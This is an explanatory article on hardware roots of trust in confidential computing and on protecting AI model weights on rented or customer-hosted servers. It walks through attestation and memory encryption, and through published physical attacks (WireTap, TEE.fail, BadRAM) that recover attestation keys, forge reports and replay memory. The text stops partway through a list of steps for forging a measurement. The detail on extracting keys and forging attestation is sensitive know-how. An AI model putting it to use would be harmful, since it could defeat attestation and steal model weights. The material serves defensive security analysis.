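# Attacks on the hardware root of trust in confidential computing, and monitoring chips from factory to data centre

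## What confidential computing promises and what it trusts

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a program run on someone else's machine while preventing the machine's operator from reading or altering the program's data. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it. A server running an AI model therefore handles the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the user's prompt and the answer in unencrypted form. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rates them too immature for AI at this scale.

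Confidential computing uses hardware to leave data unencrypted only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor and its memory isolated from the machine's operator and operating system. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to make reading a TEE's contents while the program runs not "economically or logically viable" for whoever controls the platform, as quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. This goal falls well short of perfect secrecy because it concerns the cost of an attack, which depends greatly on who is attacking and what they can physically access.

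### From encrypted weights to a released key

Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on a server rented from a cloud provider, without the provider getting a copy of the weights. This is a standard example. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, lists a similar case among its reference uses. The document comes from the body that publishes internet standards.

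The company starts by encrypting the weights. It can keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage, and it puts the decryption key on a separate key server. It also prepares a small loader program that only decrypts the weights, loads the model and returns answers. The loader holds no secrets, so every party can read its source code. The company also works out in advance the hash that a correct launch of this loader should produce. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any bit of the data changes, so the build has to be reproducible byte for byte, and even a timestamp left in one file can prevent a match.

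When the rented server starts up, its first code runs from the hardware root of trust. This is the part of the chip, including its secret and first code, that every later security check relies on and that nothing else verifies. In AMD's server chips, a small separate processor on the same piece of silicon serves as the root of trust and starts before the main cores (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*).

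One job of a root of trust is secure boot. The maker stores a public key in read-only memory and signs its firmware with the matching private key, and the chip runs only firmware with a valid signature. Each stage then checks the next before handing over control. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) points out that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, while attestation, which comes later, needs a private key on the chip. Anyone who extracts that private key can forge the chip's reports.

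Once the machine is running, the provider's hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into many virtual ones) launches the loader as a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A CVM runs an ordinary operating system, so customers don't have to rewrite their software as they did for earlier designs. AMD's secure processor generates a new encryption key for the CVM and loads it into the memory controller, where the hypervisor cannot read it. From then on, the CVM's private data is encrypted before it leaves the processor for the memory modules.

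While the hypervisor loads the CVM's memory, the secure processor measures it. For each page of memory, Asad and colleagues give the calculation as, in effect:

new digest = SHA-384(previous digest, hash of the page's contents, its address, its type, its permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each step includes the result of the one before, so the final value, called the measurement, depends on every measured byte, where it was placed and the order of loading. The measurement covers the CVM's state at launch, but not anything the CVM later reads from a disk or downloads.

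The CVM next creates a temporary key pair and asks the secure processor for an attestation report, a signed statement of what the hardware is and what software it loaded. The CVM can include 64 bytes of its choice in the request. It uses them for a hash of both its temporary public key and a random number that the key server has just sent, which ties the report to this exchange and prevents an old report from being replayed. The secure processor signs the report, including the hash, with its attestation key. On AMD chips, this key is derived from the firmware version and a secret that AMD fuses into each chip during manufacture, so every chip has its own key and a firmware update changes it.

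The key server then has several things to check:

1. The certificates. AMD's root key signs a key for the processor family, that key signs a certificate for the individual chip's attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report. The key server should carry its own copy of AMD's root certificate, since an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a fake one, and it should check that AMD has not revoked anything in the chain.
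2. The signature on the report itself.
3. The contents. The measurement has to equal the value that the company computed beforehand, debugging has to be off, the firmware must be no older than the company allows, and the 64 bytes must match the temporary key and the random number.

If all of this holds, the key server encrypts the weights' decryption key with the CVM's temporary public key, so that only the CVM can decrypt it, and sends it to the CVM. The loader then decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the AI accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), which in current designs has its own signing key and attestation report.

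Companies are at different stages with this. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a companion post to the 2025 study, described a small loader still in development. It said the company would meanwhile rely on its compute providers for physical and hypervisor security, because ways of sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established. By June 2026 NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, had a reference architecture that runs the whole sequence on a customer's own servers. The speed penalty is modest. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that throughput fell by between 1 and 7.5 percent in the company's tests of one large model. The weak spot is more often the software that connects the report to the key. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, found a lack of mature software for that step. An open standard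 for tying weights to approved hardware appeared in September 2026, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence, not real chips, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

### What a valid report leaves open

The key server has verified that a genuine AMD chip, with known firmware, launched a known set of bytes. If the company's loader has a flaw, or someone slipped a backdoor into it before the build, the chip will still measure the bad version correctly and sign the result. A measurement identifies the code without showing how it will behave, which is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic spend so long on source audits and reproducible builds.

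The attestation report also doesn't cover what happens after it is produced. If an attacker breaks into the CVM through an ordinary software bug an hour after launch, the earlier report stays the same, and according to NVIDIA the attestation exchange typically happens once, at start-up. Repeating the exchange helps with some of these later attacks. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) accompanies a draft framework for continuous attestation, written on the premise that confidential computing removes large classes of cloud threats but not all of them.

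The AMD report that Asad and colleagues describe has fields for the guest's policy, the measurement, firmware versions, platform settings, the chip's identity and the signing key, but none for where the machine is, who has it or whether anyone has opened the case. A server can therefore produce a report that passes whether it is in the agreed data centre or on a workbench in another country. Even the chip's identity is optional. Some cloud providers dislike having their chips individually identifiable, so AMD offers them an alternative signing key whose certificates omit the chip's number.

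Recent AMD firmware provides one partial exception on tampering. At start-up, it checks whether two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, a trick that researchers used in a published attack, and the attestation report has a flag showing whether the check finished. The check catches this one kind of interference with memory but does not detect other physical tampering with the machine.

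### Who drops off the list of trusted parties, and who stays

Cohere, a company that sells access to AI models, notes in its *Security Model* that without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. With a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the customer no longer needs to trust the hypervisor, the host operating system, the provider's management and monitoring software, employees with administrator access, other tenants on the same machine, or the network and storage. Anyone who controls the host can still switch the CVM off, because the hardware doesn't guarantee availability. Some information also leaks through timing and shared caches.

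The list of what remains is shorter. For AMD's system, going by Asad and colleagues, it comes to this:

| Still trusted | What the customer is relying on |
|---|---|
| The maker's design and manufacturing | There is no backdoor in the silicon |
| The maker's key provisioning | Root keys stay secret, and the certificate service gives out authentic certificates |
| Firmware and microcode | No flaw lets an attacker past the boundary or at the chip's secrets |
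| Standard cryptography | The encryption, hashing and signature methods hold |
| Whoever can touch the running machine | Nobody probes the memory bus, disturbs the voltage or opens the chip |
| The customer's own software | No bug lets an attacker in through normal inputs |

The company must also trust the key server, since it determines which environments count as trustworthy. If the company uses the cloud provider's own key service, it must trust the provider again, because the provider may be able to bypass the access policy. A thief who takes over the company's administrator account may also be able to bypass the policy by editing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss avoiding these risks by running the key service inside the TEE, though this is harder to engineer.

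Asad and colleagues describe confidential computing as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. That seems fair, but the one party can fail. Researchers have already used a chain of firmware flaws to extract the root attestation secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips. That secret was enough to forge attestation reports.

The row on physical access is odd because, in most clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor also owns the building. The customer assumes that this company might attack with software but trusts it not to attack with a probe. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop, and there is a case for doing so, since a rogue administrator can attack thousands of machines from a keyboard, whereas a physical attack means visiting each one with equipment. But the exclusion fits badly with the most sensitive use, which is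 protecting models whose theft would be most dangerous. The research organisation RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for these models in its report on securing model weights, and as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the conditions, the TEE has to include protection against physical attacks.

The division is also hard to maintain in practice. The AMD primer counts technicians who handle switched-off hardware as untrusted. An attacker installs an interposer, a circuit board between the processor and its memory module, while the machine is off, and the board reads or alters the signals once the machine is on.

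### The board and the package

Physical attacks vary widely in difficulty. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor's *SoK*, a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, distinguishes attacks on the board from attacks inside the chip. A board attacker can add, remove or swap components, or tap or change the wiring between them, but can only observe and manipulate the inputs and outputs of an intact chip. A chip attacker works directly on the silicon and metal, for example by placing microscopic probes on internal wires or hiding a malicious circuit in the chip during manufacture.

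Board attacks, as they define them, include making a chip misbehave with a carefully timed voltage dip and inferring a key from the chip's power use. Both exploit the behaviour of an unaltered chip through its connections to the outside.

Attacking a chip costs much more than attacking a board. Features on a board are between a hundred and a million times bigger than those on a chip, so a board attacker can use soldering irons and microscopes, while a chip attacker needs probing stations and ion beams. A board also has at most thousands of components to understand, while a chip may have more than a billion transistors. Harrison and colleagues therefore find the phrase "hardware root of trust" too crude, and prefer to say that hardware which is hard to attack can protect hardware which is easier to attack. If everything leaving the chip is encrypted, and the chip can detect any change to what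 comes back, a board attacker gains very little and has to attack the chip instead.

Confidential computing leaves data unencrypted inside the processor package and encrypts it outside. Whether this protects the data depends on how strong the encryption is and whether the chip detects altered or outdated data.

The defences a system needs also depend on how much the attacker stands to gain. Harrison and colleagues cite the Xbox One games console, whose designers treated every exposed pin on the board as a point of attack but did not worry about attacks inside the chip, because these cost more than several video games. A frontier AI model can represent billions of dollars of investment, so that reasoning does not apply to a government-backed thief. Harrison and colleagues accept that against such adversaries a system needs defences both on the board and inside the chip.

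### Three kinds of attacker

The makers designed confidential computing to protect a tenant from its host. The attacker might be a dishonest employee of the cloud provider, an intruder who has taken over the provider's systems, or, in NVIDIA's reference architecture, a customer that hosts the AI company's model in its own server room. The host could steal weights and prompts. It often already has the encrypted weights, so it would need only one forged report that the key server accepts to complete the theft, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, argued in a keynote abstract (Clinton, 2026) that models able to find software bugs will give defenders a lasting advantage, but that a leak of the weights would reverse it overnight. He has an interest in the subject, but his point that so much depends on protecting one file is hard to dispute.

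Ruiloba Portilla surveys proposals for a different situation, in which the chip is supposed to hold its owner to a rule and the owner is the attacker. In some, the chip would sign certificates of what it computed, so that a developer could show a regulator or a foreign government which model it trained and on what data. In others, the chip would refuse to run forbidden work. An attack would put the proof of what a machine ran at risk. The owner has the hardware indefinitely, can practise on spare units and has no tenant who might notice.

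*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype that uses Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU to produce signed evidence about how someone trained, tested or used a language model, with less than 11 percent overhead for common operations. One design requirement is that a malicious prover, the party running the model, cannot generate false evidence. However, the paper excludes physical attacks, including probes on the memory bus and swapped GPUs. This exclusion is usual in cloud computing and may be reasonable when the prover rents its machines. A prover who owns them has both the physical access and the motive to carry out such attacks, and the security argument does not cover that case.

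An attacker in the supply chain can attack everyone downstream at once. The attacker could be the chip maker, a contractor, someone who has broken into either, or anyone who handles the hardware before it reaches the data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the planted flaws as the same ones that might occur by accident in a TEE or an accelerator. They expose weights, prompts and proof of what a machine ran on every affected machine. Attestation is little help against a flaw planted at the source, because the chip is genuine, its key has a proper certificate and the signature is valid. Some defences do work against tampering in transit. Ruiloba Portilla mentions servers that will not boot until the customer enters a secret known only to the customer and the manufacturer. This can hinder a thief in a warehouse but not a dishonest manufacturer, who knows the secret and built the mechanism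 that checks it.

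## Deterministic memory encryption and reading the memory bus

Harrison and colleagues argued that someone who attacks only the circuit board gains little if the chip encrypts everything it sends out and can detect any change to what comes back. Current server processors encrypt what they send to memory with a strong cipher, but the encryption is deterministic, so an observer can see when the same data appears twice. In 2025, researchers used those repeats to steal signing keys.

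### Why servers encrypt memory this way

A processor exchanges data with its memory in 64-byte pieces called cache lines, in no fixed order and many millions of times a second. Every read has to wait for decryption, so the encryption must be very fast. Intel and AMD place an encryption engine in the memory controller, on the path to the memory modules. According to *YAVIN* (2026), a design for secure computing inside memory chips, both companies use the AES cipher in a mode called XTS.

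AES turns a 16-byte block of data into a different 16-byte block under a secret key, and nobody has a practical way to reverse this without the key. A mode is a rule for applying the cipher to many blocks. Cryptographers originally designed XTS for disks and similar storage, as *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) points out, and it suits memory for much the same reasons. The encrypted data takes up exactly as much room as the original, and the chip can decrypt any block without consulting its neighbours or any stored record. The formula for one block is:

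C = E₁(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the plaintext block, C is the ciphertext, E₁ is AES under a first key, and ⊕ (exclusive or) compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. T is the tweak, which depends on the address:

T = E₂(address) ⊗ αʲ

E₂ is AES under a second key, and j is the block's position within the cache line, which holds four blocks. Multiplying by a power of the constant α gives each block in the line its own tweak. AMD also derives its tweak from the physical address. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) explains that this protects against an attacker moving encrypted blocks between addresses.

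Nothing in the formula changes between one write and the next. A toy version with four-bit blocks shows the result. Suppose the tweak is 0110 at address A and 1011 at address B, and a program makes four writes:

| Write | Address | Plaintext | Plaintext ⊕ tweak | After the cipher | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0001 | 0111 | 1100 | 1010 |
| 2 | A | 0000 | 0110 | 0011 | 0101 |
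| 3 | A | 0001 | 0111 | 1100 | 1010 |
| 4 | B | 0001 | 1010 | 1001 | 0010 |

Because the encryption is deterministic, an observer who has no key and sees only the last column can tell that the program wrote one value to A, then a different one, then the first one again. The fourth write carries the same data as the first but looks unrelated because its address differs. In a technical paper on its memory protections, Intel (2026) calls the method a codebook, since an observer can gradually compile a dictionary for each address. The dictionary works only while the key stays the same, and the processor normally generates a new key at each restart.

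Intel's first TEE, SGX, protected memory better. It isolates part of a single program in what Intel calls an enclave. SGX began on desktop chips, with an encryption engine that kept a version number for every protected line and used it in the encryption, so writing the same data twice gave two different ciphertexts. The engine arranged the version numbers in a tree and stored the top level inside the processor, so that nobody could restore an old value without being detected.

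The tree took up memory and slowed every access. As of 2019, the largest enclave memory on sale was 93.5 MB, out of 128 MB set aside. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why Intel removed the tree when it moved SGX to servers. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can protect by eight but adds another memory access to check. Protection on desktop chips eventually reached 512 MB, and the goal for servers was 1 TB, which would have required about four more levels. Removing the tree left only a small delay for encryption. According to a note under the paper's last table on memory protection, the new scheme keeps data confidential only from a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data.

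### Recovering a signing key without breaking AES

Revealing that data has repeated is a serious leak when a block can hold only a few possible values and which one it holds depends on a secret. Signing keys are much more vulnerable to this than most of a model's weights, which are probably hard to attack this way because they form long runs of varied numbers that an observer cannot guess.

Intel's attestation uses a signature method called ECDSA. The signer holds a private key, d, and picks a new secret random number, k, for each signature. Multiplying a fixed public point on an elliptic curve by k gives a number r, and the signer then computes:

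s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

Here h is the hash of the message and n is a fixed public number. "Mod n" means that only the remainder after dividing by n counts. The signature consists of r and s. A reader of the signed message knows h, r, s and n but neither d nor k, and one equation is not enough to find both. If k leaks, a single signature gives away the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

For example, suppose n = 23, d = 7, k = 5, h = 10 and r = 3. The signature then has s = 20. Someone who learns that k was 5 can compute (20 × 5 − 10) / 3 = 30. Dividing 30 by 23 leaves a remainder of 7, which is the private key d. Real keys have up to 78 digits, but the calculation is no harder for a computer.

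The leak comes from the way software multiplies the public point by k. Processing k one bit at a time is slow, so the software processes it in slices of a few bits. It first fills a small table with multiples of the point, then fetches the entry that matches each slice. Four-bit slices need a table of sixteen entries. An observer on the memory bus records each entry's ciphertext as the software fills the table. When the software later fetches an entry, the observer recognises the ciphertext and learns four bits of k. After the last slice, the observer has all of k without decrypting any memory blocks.

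Careful programmers write signing code to be "constant-time", meaning that neither its running time nor the addresses it uses depend on the secret. That stops many older attacks, but the values the code stores in memory still depend on the secret. In a dissertation on server TEEs, Wilke showed that an attacker can learn about the plaintext just by watching deterministic ciphertexts for changes.

### From a $170,000 analyser to second-hand parts

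For years, the best argument against worrying about attacks on the memory bus was the equipment they required. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) put an interposer in a machine running the original SGX, with its integrity tree intact. They recorded the memory addresses and ignored the encrypted data. The addresses travel unencrypted because ordinary memory modules cannot decrypt them. The researchers used the pattern of addresses from a single run to recover most of the sensitive data handled by a spell-checker and a database program.

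The price of about $170,000 that later writers took from this work was for buying one signal analyser. The same survey of suppliers listed two others for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so a determined thief could already have afforded the attack in 2019, at about a twentieth of the quoted price.

In 2025, WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, further reduced the cost of reading the memory bus. The team built an interposer for DDR4, the older of the two kinds of memory now common in servers, from second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000. They used this passive interposer, which read signals without altering them, on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they extracted a machine's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. They used the key to decrypt data on Phala and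 Secret, two blockchain networks that rely on SGX for privacy, and to fake proofs of storage on a third, Crust.

WireTap did not extend to the processors that run most confidential virtual machines (CVMs), because these use faster DDR5 memory. In October 2025, an overlapping team, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, published *TEE.fail*, an attack that does. They again kept the cost under $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated logic analysers. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's security notice, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as well.

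The $1,000 covers parts but not expertise. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX to run, and the interposer could monitor only one memory channel. The researchers therefore had to work out how the processor spreads addresses across the modules, then use their control of the operating system to move the data they wanted onto the monitored channel. But this work has to be done only once for each type of machine, and others can reuse it.

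On Intel's processors, Chuang and colleagues targeted the key at the top of the chip's attestation system, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel fuses a secret into each processor and keeps a copy, so both Intel and the processor can derive the same PCK, for which Intel issues a certificate. An enclave written by Intel uses the PCK to certify the attestation keys that sign individual reports, and both SGX and TDX depend on this certification. The enclave runs in deterministically encrypted memory like any other, so its working data crosses the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues recovered the PCK from a single signing operation.

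The machine had the status "UpToDate", which Intel's system gives to a genuine platform with current security updates. No update existed for this weakness, so the status did not reflect it. With the PCK, the researchers certified their own attestation keys and signed any SGX or TDX reports they chose, on any processor, with no TEE running. The forged reports also let them defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs.

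In earlier software attacks, a malicious hypervisor could read a CVM's encrypted memory and watch for repeated ciphertext. AMD responded on Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding, which blocks the hypervisor from reading that memory. Intel's processors similarly return a fixed pattern to software that tries to read it. Neither feature changes the data sent to the memory modules. Chuang and colleagues read the ciphertext from the bus and extracted signing keys from the constant-time ECDSA code of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside an AMD CVM. These keys belonged to software in the CVM. On AMD's chips, a separate secure processor signs the attestation reports, and the researchers do not report extracting its key.

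### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one leaked workload

To read a particular workload from the memory bus, an attacker needs an interposer in the machine running it at the time. In the example of the AI company that rents a server, the thief would have to get into the provider's data centre, find the right server and tap it while the loader handled the weights' decryption key.

A stolen attestation key removes nearly all of this. The thief can buy a server of an approved type and take as long as necessary to extract its key at home. A program on an ordinary computer then sends the company's key server a report with the correct measurement, the right firmware version and a valid chain of certificates. If the key server accepts any genuine chip, it sends back the weights' decryption key in a form the thief can decrypt. The thief still has to obtain the encrypted weights, but never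 needs to go near the company's own servers, which may be protected by guards and locked cages.

One extracted key can therefore endanger everybody who accepts reports from that type of chip while the key's certificate remains valid. The maker can revoke the certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft, and a passive interposer on the thief's own machine gives nobody else a reason to look. A forged report also does not prove what a machine ran. BuilderNet is an Ethereum service that uses TDX to handle transactions worth millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

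A forged report still carries the certificate of the chip whose key the attacker stole, so a key server that accepts only a short list of known chips will reject the report unless that chip is on the list.

Better protection of the attestation system would not solve the whole problem either, because an application that gives every machine the same secret is only as safe as the least protected machine. The Secret network, for example, shares one master key among all the machines that validate its transactions. The researchers could have used their stolen PCK to join the network, but instead they read one machine's private key for the network directly from the bus and used it to obtain the master key.

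### Whether physical access is in scope

Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix for the chips already sold. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and to Battering RAM, an attack that alters memory addresses instead of only reading bus traffic. It said that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption, as the 2021 paper had stated, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Its notice on TEE.fail took the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also said that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, the same answer that AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* had given to an earlier attack requiring access to the motherboard.

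The chip makers have a reasonable case for not promising to stop physical attacks on memory. These attacks scale far less well than the software attacks that the makers do promise to stop, and a large cloud provider controls who enters its buildings. Bringing back Intel's tree would slow down every customer's work to stop an attack that most of them will never face. The makers also have to exclude some attacks, since an attacker with enough money can open the processor itself. Intel published the limitation four years before WireTap.

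AMD's documents support its position less well. Its 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, which the company cites for its scope, has a table of threats with two rows for physical attacks, one for analysing memory chips from a machine that is no longer running and one for corrupting memory while a virtual machine runs. TEE.fail fits neither row, because it reads the memory traffic of a running machine without changing anything. The accompanying text places attacks on the integrity of live memory out of scope and describes them as very complex, requiring "a significant level of local access and resources". TEE.fail still requires local access, but its cost of $1,000 is not significant.

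A year later, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that encrypting all of memory gives "strong protection against cold boot, DRAM interface snooping, and similar types of attacks". A cold-boot attack reads the data left in memory chips after the power goes off. DRAM is the type of memory in question, and TEE.fail can fairly be described as snooping on its interface. Kaplan and colleagues said that SEV, the family of features that includes SEV-SNP, gives the same protection against physical attacks, and that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre could not get at a customer's data.

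Chuang and colleagues object that makers designed server TEEs for data centres whose operator handles physical security, yet many applications adopt TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it. The developers of these networks had dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work.

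The makers encouraged that use. Johnson and colleagues write that most owners of cloud hardware want to be able to promise customers that they need not trust the host. They give the limit on physical protection later, in a note to a table. In *SEV-SNP*, an AMD slide presentation, Singh recommends the technology for any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted, but the only physical attacks its threat model lists as prevented are "offline" ones.

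Intel has the stronger case on what its technical papers said, and the researchers on what a customer would have understood. Intel's wording has since become plainer. On whether server SGX keeps memory confidential from hardware attacks, the entry in the 2021 table was "Yes", with an asterisk, and in the 2026 paper it is "Partial". Intel also says that relying parties should understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and that a platform's owner can help by identifying which certificates belong to its machines. This arrangement may be acceptable for a company renting from a large, reputable cloud provider, but it doesn't help in the cases from the previous section where the AI company's customer hosts the model, or where the chip's owner is the party under inspection.

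### Changes to the encryption

The direct remedy is to make every write look different by mixing in a number that never repeats under the same key. Intel's server chips already do this on the link between two processors on the same board, which is exposed in much the same way as the memory bus. Johnson and colleagues describe an engine that encrypts protected traffic on that link with a changing counter and detects alteration and replay. This is easier on a link because the processor at each end can keep count. An ordinary memory module only stores what it receives, so the processor has to keep a count for every cache line and store it where an attacker cannot reset it to an earlier value. That again requires the tree, or something that does the same job.

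Researchers have been trying to do this with less overhead. *SecScale* (2024) reported finding no proposal from the previous three years that combined large protected memory, a modest slowdown and replay protection on ordinary hardware. It proposed its own design, which lets the processor use data first and verify it slightly later. *Secure Scattered Memory* replaces conventional encryption with secret sharing, which splits data into pieces that reveal nothing separately. It reported 10 percent more overhead than AES-XTS, with replay protection included. If a commercial chip could match that figure, the old argument that replay protection adds too much overhead would be much weaker, but these are research designs and a manufacturer would have to build new silicon to use them.

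Intel already sells an optional integrity mode, which stores a check value of about 28 bits with each cache line. Intel says this mode gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It does not protect against an attacker who only reads the memory bus, because the ciphertext still repeats. Intel's 2026 paper rates confidentiality against physical attack as "Partial" with or without it.

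Software can supply some of the missing randomness. A programmer can reserve part of each 16-byte block for a random value, so that the same secret looks different each time the program stores it. The value has to change on every write, because Intel warns that adding randomness once only makes the dictionary larger. It also takes up space. AMD's hardware disguises the contents of a CVM's registers with a changing value before saving them to memory, but AMD leaves the rest of the guest's memory to software developers. Adding randomness in software is practical for a cryptography library that handles a few keys, but far less so for everything an AI model keeps in memory.

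WireTap also proposes encrypting the signature inside the attestation report. This could help because, by the equation for d, an attacker who has learned k still needs s to calculate the private key. The paper proposes faster memory buses too, but TEE.fail's success against DDR5 a few weeks later suggests that speed alone would not delay attackers for long.

The changes to the encryption itself cannot be delivered as updates. Firmware and microcode can alter how a processor starts up, which features it enables and how it carries out some instructions, but every cache line passes through an encryption engine that is fixed circuitry. The engine has no per-line counters or logic for checking them. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has confirmed it cannot change the engine with a microcode update, and they expect bus interposition to remain a viable attack for the foreseeable future. Meanwhile,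 several of the blockchain projects have begun checking where a machine is, or accepting only particular processors known to be in secure buildings.

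## Freshness and replayed or discarded memory writes

TEE.fail only observed traffic on the memory bus. An attacker who can also change what the memory holds can make the processor read old data as if it were current. The old data decrypts without error because the processor encrypted it with the same key for the same address. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published three attacks that exploit this on server processors without breaking the encryption, using parts that cost about $10, $50 and $159.

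### Encrypted, unaltered and out of date

Memory protection can offer three separate guarantees. Confidentiality means that someone who sees the stored data cannot tell what it is. Integrity means that the processor can detect data that someone has altered or made up. Freshness means that data read from memory is the latest version written, not an older copy.

Chip makers often include freshness in their definition of integrity. In a conference talk on Intel's first SGX chips, Gueron (2016) defined integrity as reading back the data "most recently written". AMD promises that under SEV-SNP, a CVM able to read a private page "must always read the value it last wrote". Intel's engine checked freshness with cryptography, whereas AMD relies on controlling who can write to the page.

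To see how memory can have confidentiality and integrity without freshness, suppose a program keeps a setting for whether outsiders may debug it. The setting is "yes" while the operator prepares the machine and "no" afterwards. The processor encrypts each value and stores a message authentication code (MAC) beside it, a check value that nobody can compute without a secret key:

tag = MAC(key, address, ciphertext)

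An attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext cannot produce the matching tag, and moving the data to another address also causes a mismatch. But an attacker who copied the ciphertext and its tag while the setting was "yes" can put both back later. The tag still matches, because the processor made it for that ciphertext at that address, so the program reads "yes" again.

### Counters and the hash tree

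The obvious repair is to include a version number that goes up with every write:

tag = MAC(key, address, version, ciphertext)

The processor then needs the current version number of every line of memory. There are too many to fit on the chip, so it must keep most of them in memory too, where the attacker can restore an old version number along with the old data and tag.

The tree in Intel's original SGX solved this problem. In *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, Gueron (2016) drew the security boundary around the processor package and treated the memory outside it as open to tampering. The engine grouped the memory lines' 56-bit version numbers and gave each group its own MAC, calculated with another version number from the level above. This structure repeated up to a top level inside the processor.

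The following toy example has only one group. A program writes to line 3, and the attacker then restores everything in memory to its earlier state:

| Item | Stored in | Before the write | After the write | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 3 and its MAC | Memory | Old | New | Old |
| Version of line 3 | Memory | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| MAC over the group's versions | Memory | Made with 52 | Made with 53 | Made with 52 |
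| Version of the group | Processor | 52 | 53 | 53 |

When the processor next reads line 3, it recalculates the group's MAC using 53 and finds that it differs from the stored one. The attacker cannot make the two match without changing a number inside the chip. In SGX, a mismatch locked the processor.

A real tree has several levels, so reads have to check the path to the top and writes have to update it. Wilke puts the extra memory for the tree and MACs at roughly 25 percent and the slowdown at up to 14 percent, for a protected area of only 128 or 256 MB. At the same ratio, a server protecting 1 TB would need about a quarter of a terabyte for the tree and MACs. According to *SecScale*, Intel announced in 2021 that it would drop the old SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation desktop processors because the overheads had come to outweigh the benefits. The server version that replaced it can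 protect up to 512 GB per processor but does not guarantee freshness.

### Guarding the door instead of checking the data

Server designs try to stop outsiders from writing to protected memory, so that there should never be old data to detect. AMD's chips keep a reverse map table, which lists the owner of each page of physical memory and the address at which the owner expects to find it. If the hypervisor tries to write to a CVM's page, the processor looks up the page in the table and blocks the write.

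Intel's TDX has two memory integrity modes. The default, logical integrity, uses one spare bit beside each 64-byte line to mark it as belonging to a CVM. A write by the host clears the bit, and the processor detects this when the CVM next uses the line. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds the 28-bit check value mentioned earlier, a MAC. A random guess at the MAC has about a one in 268 million chance of being right, and a wrong guess makes the processor take that memory location out of use. The MAC covers the ciphertext, the address-based tweak, the ownership bit and a key, but no version number, and it is stored in the same memory as the data. An old line restored with its old MAC therefore still passes the check.

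These rules hold only if every write goes through the processor's checks and then reaches the right place in memory. *CacheWarp*, a software attack on AMD's processors, broke the second condition. A malicious hypervisor interrupted a CVM at a chosen moment and made the processor discard modified data in its cache before it was written to memory, so the CVM carried on with the older values. AMD could fix this with a microcode update because the fault was inside the chip. The later attacks interfere with the memory modules or the wires leading to them, which the processor is much less able to check.

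### BadRAM and false memory sizes

Each memory module carries a small chip that reports the module's size and layout to the computer at start-up. In BadRAM, an attack disclosed in December 2024, the attacker rewrites this information so that the module appears twice its real size. The processor then uses one more address bit than the module has. The module ignores the extra bit, so two different processor addresses, called aliases, lead to the same physical location.

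The aliases defeat access rules based on addresses. The reverse map table may assign one address to a CVM and its alias to the hypervisor. The processor then lets the hypervisor write to the alias, which changes the CVM's data. Wilke and co-authors also found that AMD left the reverse map table unencrypted. By editing the table through an alias, they could swap two pages of a CVM's memory, which re-enabled a family of older attacks that AMD had designed SEV-SNP to prevent.

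Their most serious result was a forged measurement. AMD's secure processor keeps the measurement of each CVM in a page of encrypted memory until the launch is complete. It uses one key for all of these pages and changes the key only when the machine restarts. The attack therefore goes in two stages:

1. The attacker launches the customer's genuine software once and copies the encrypted measurement.
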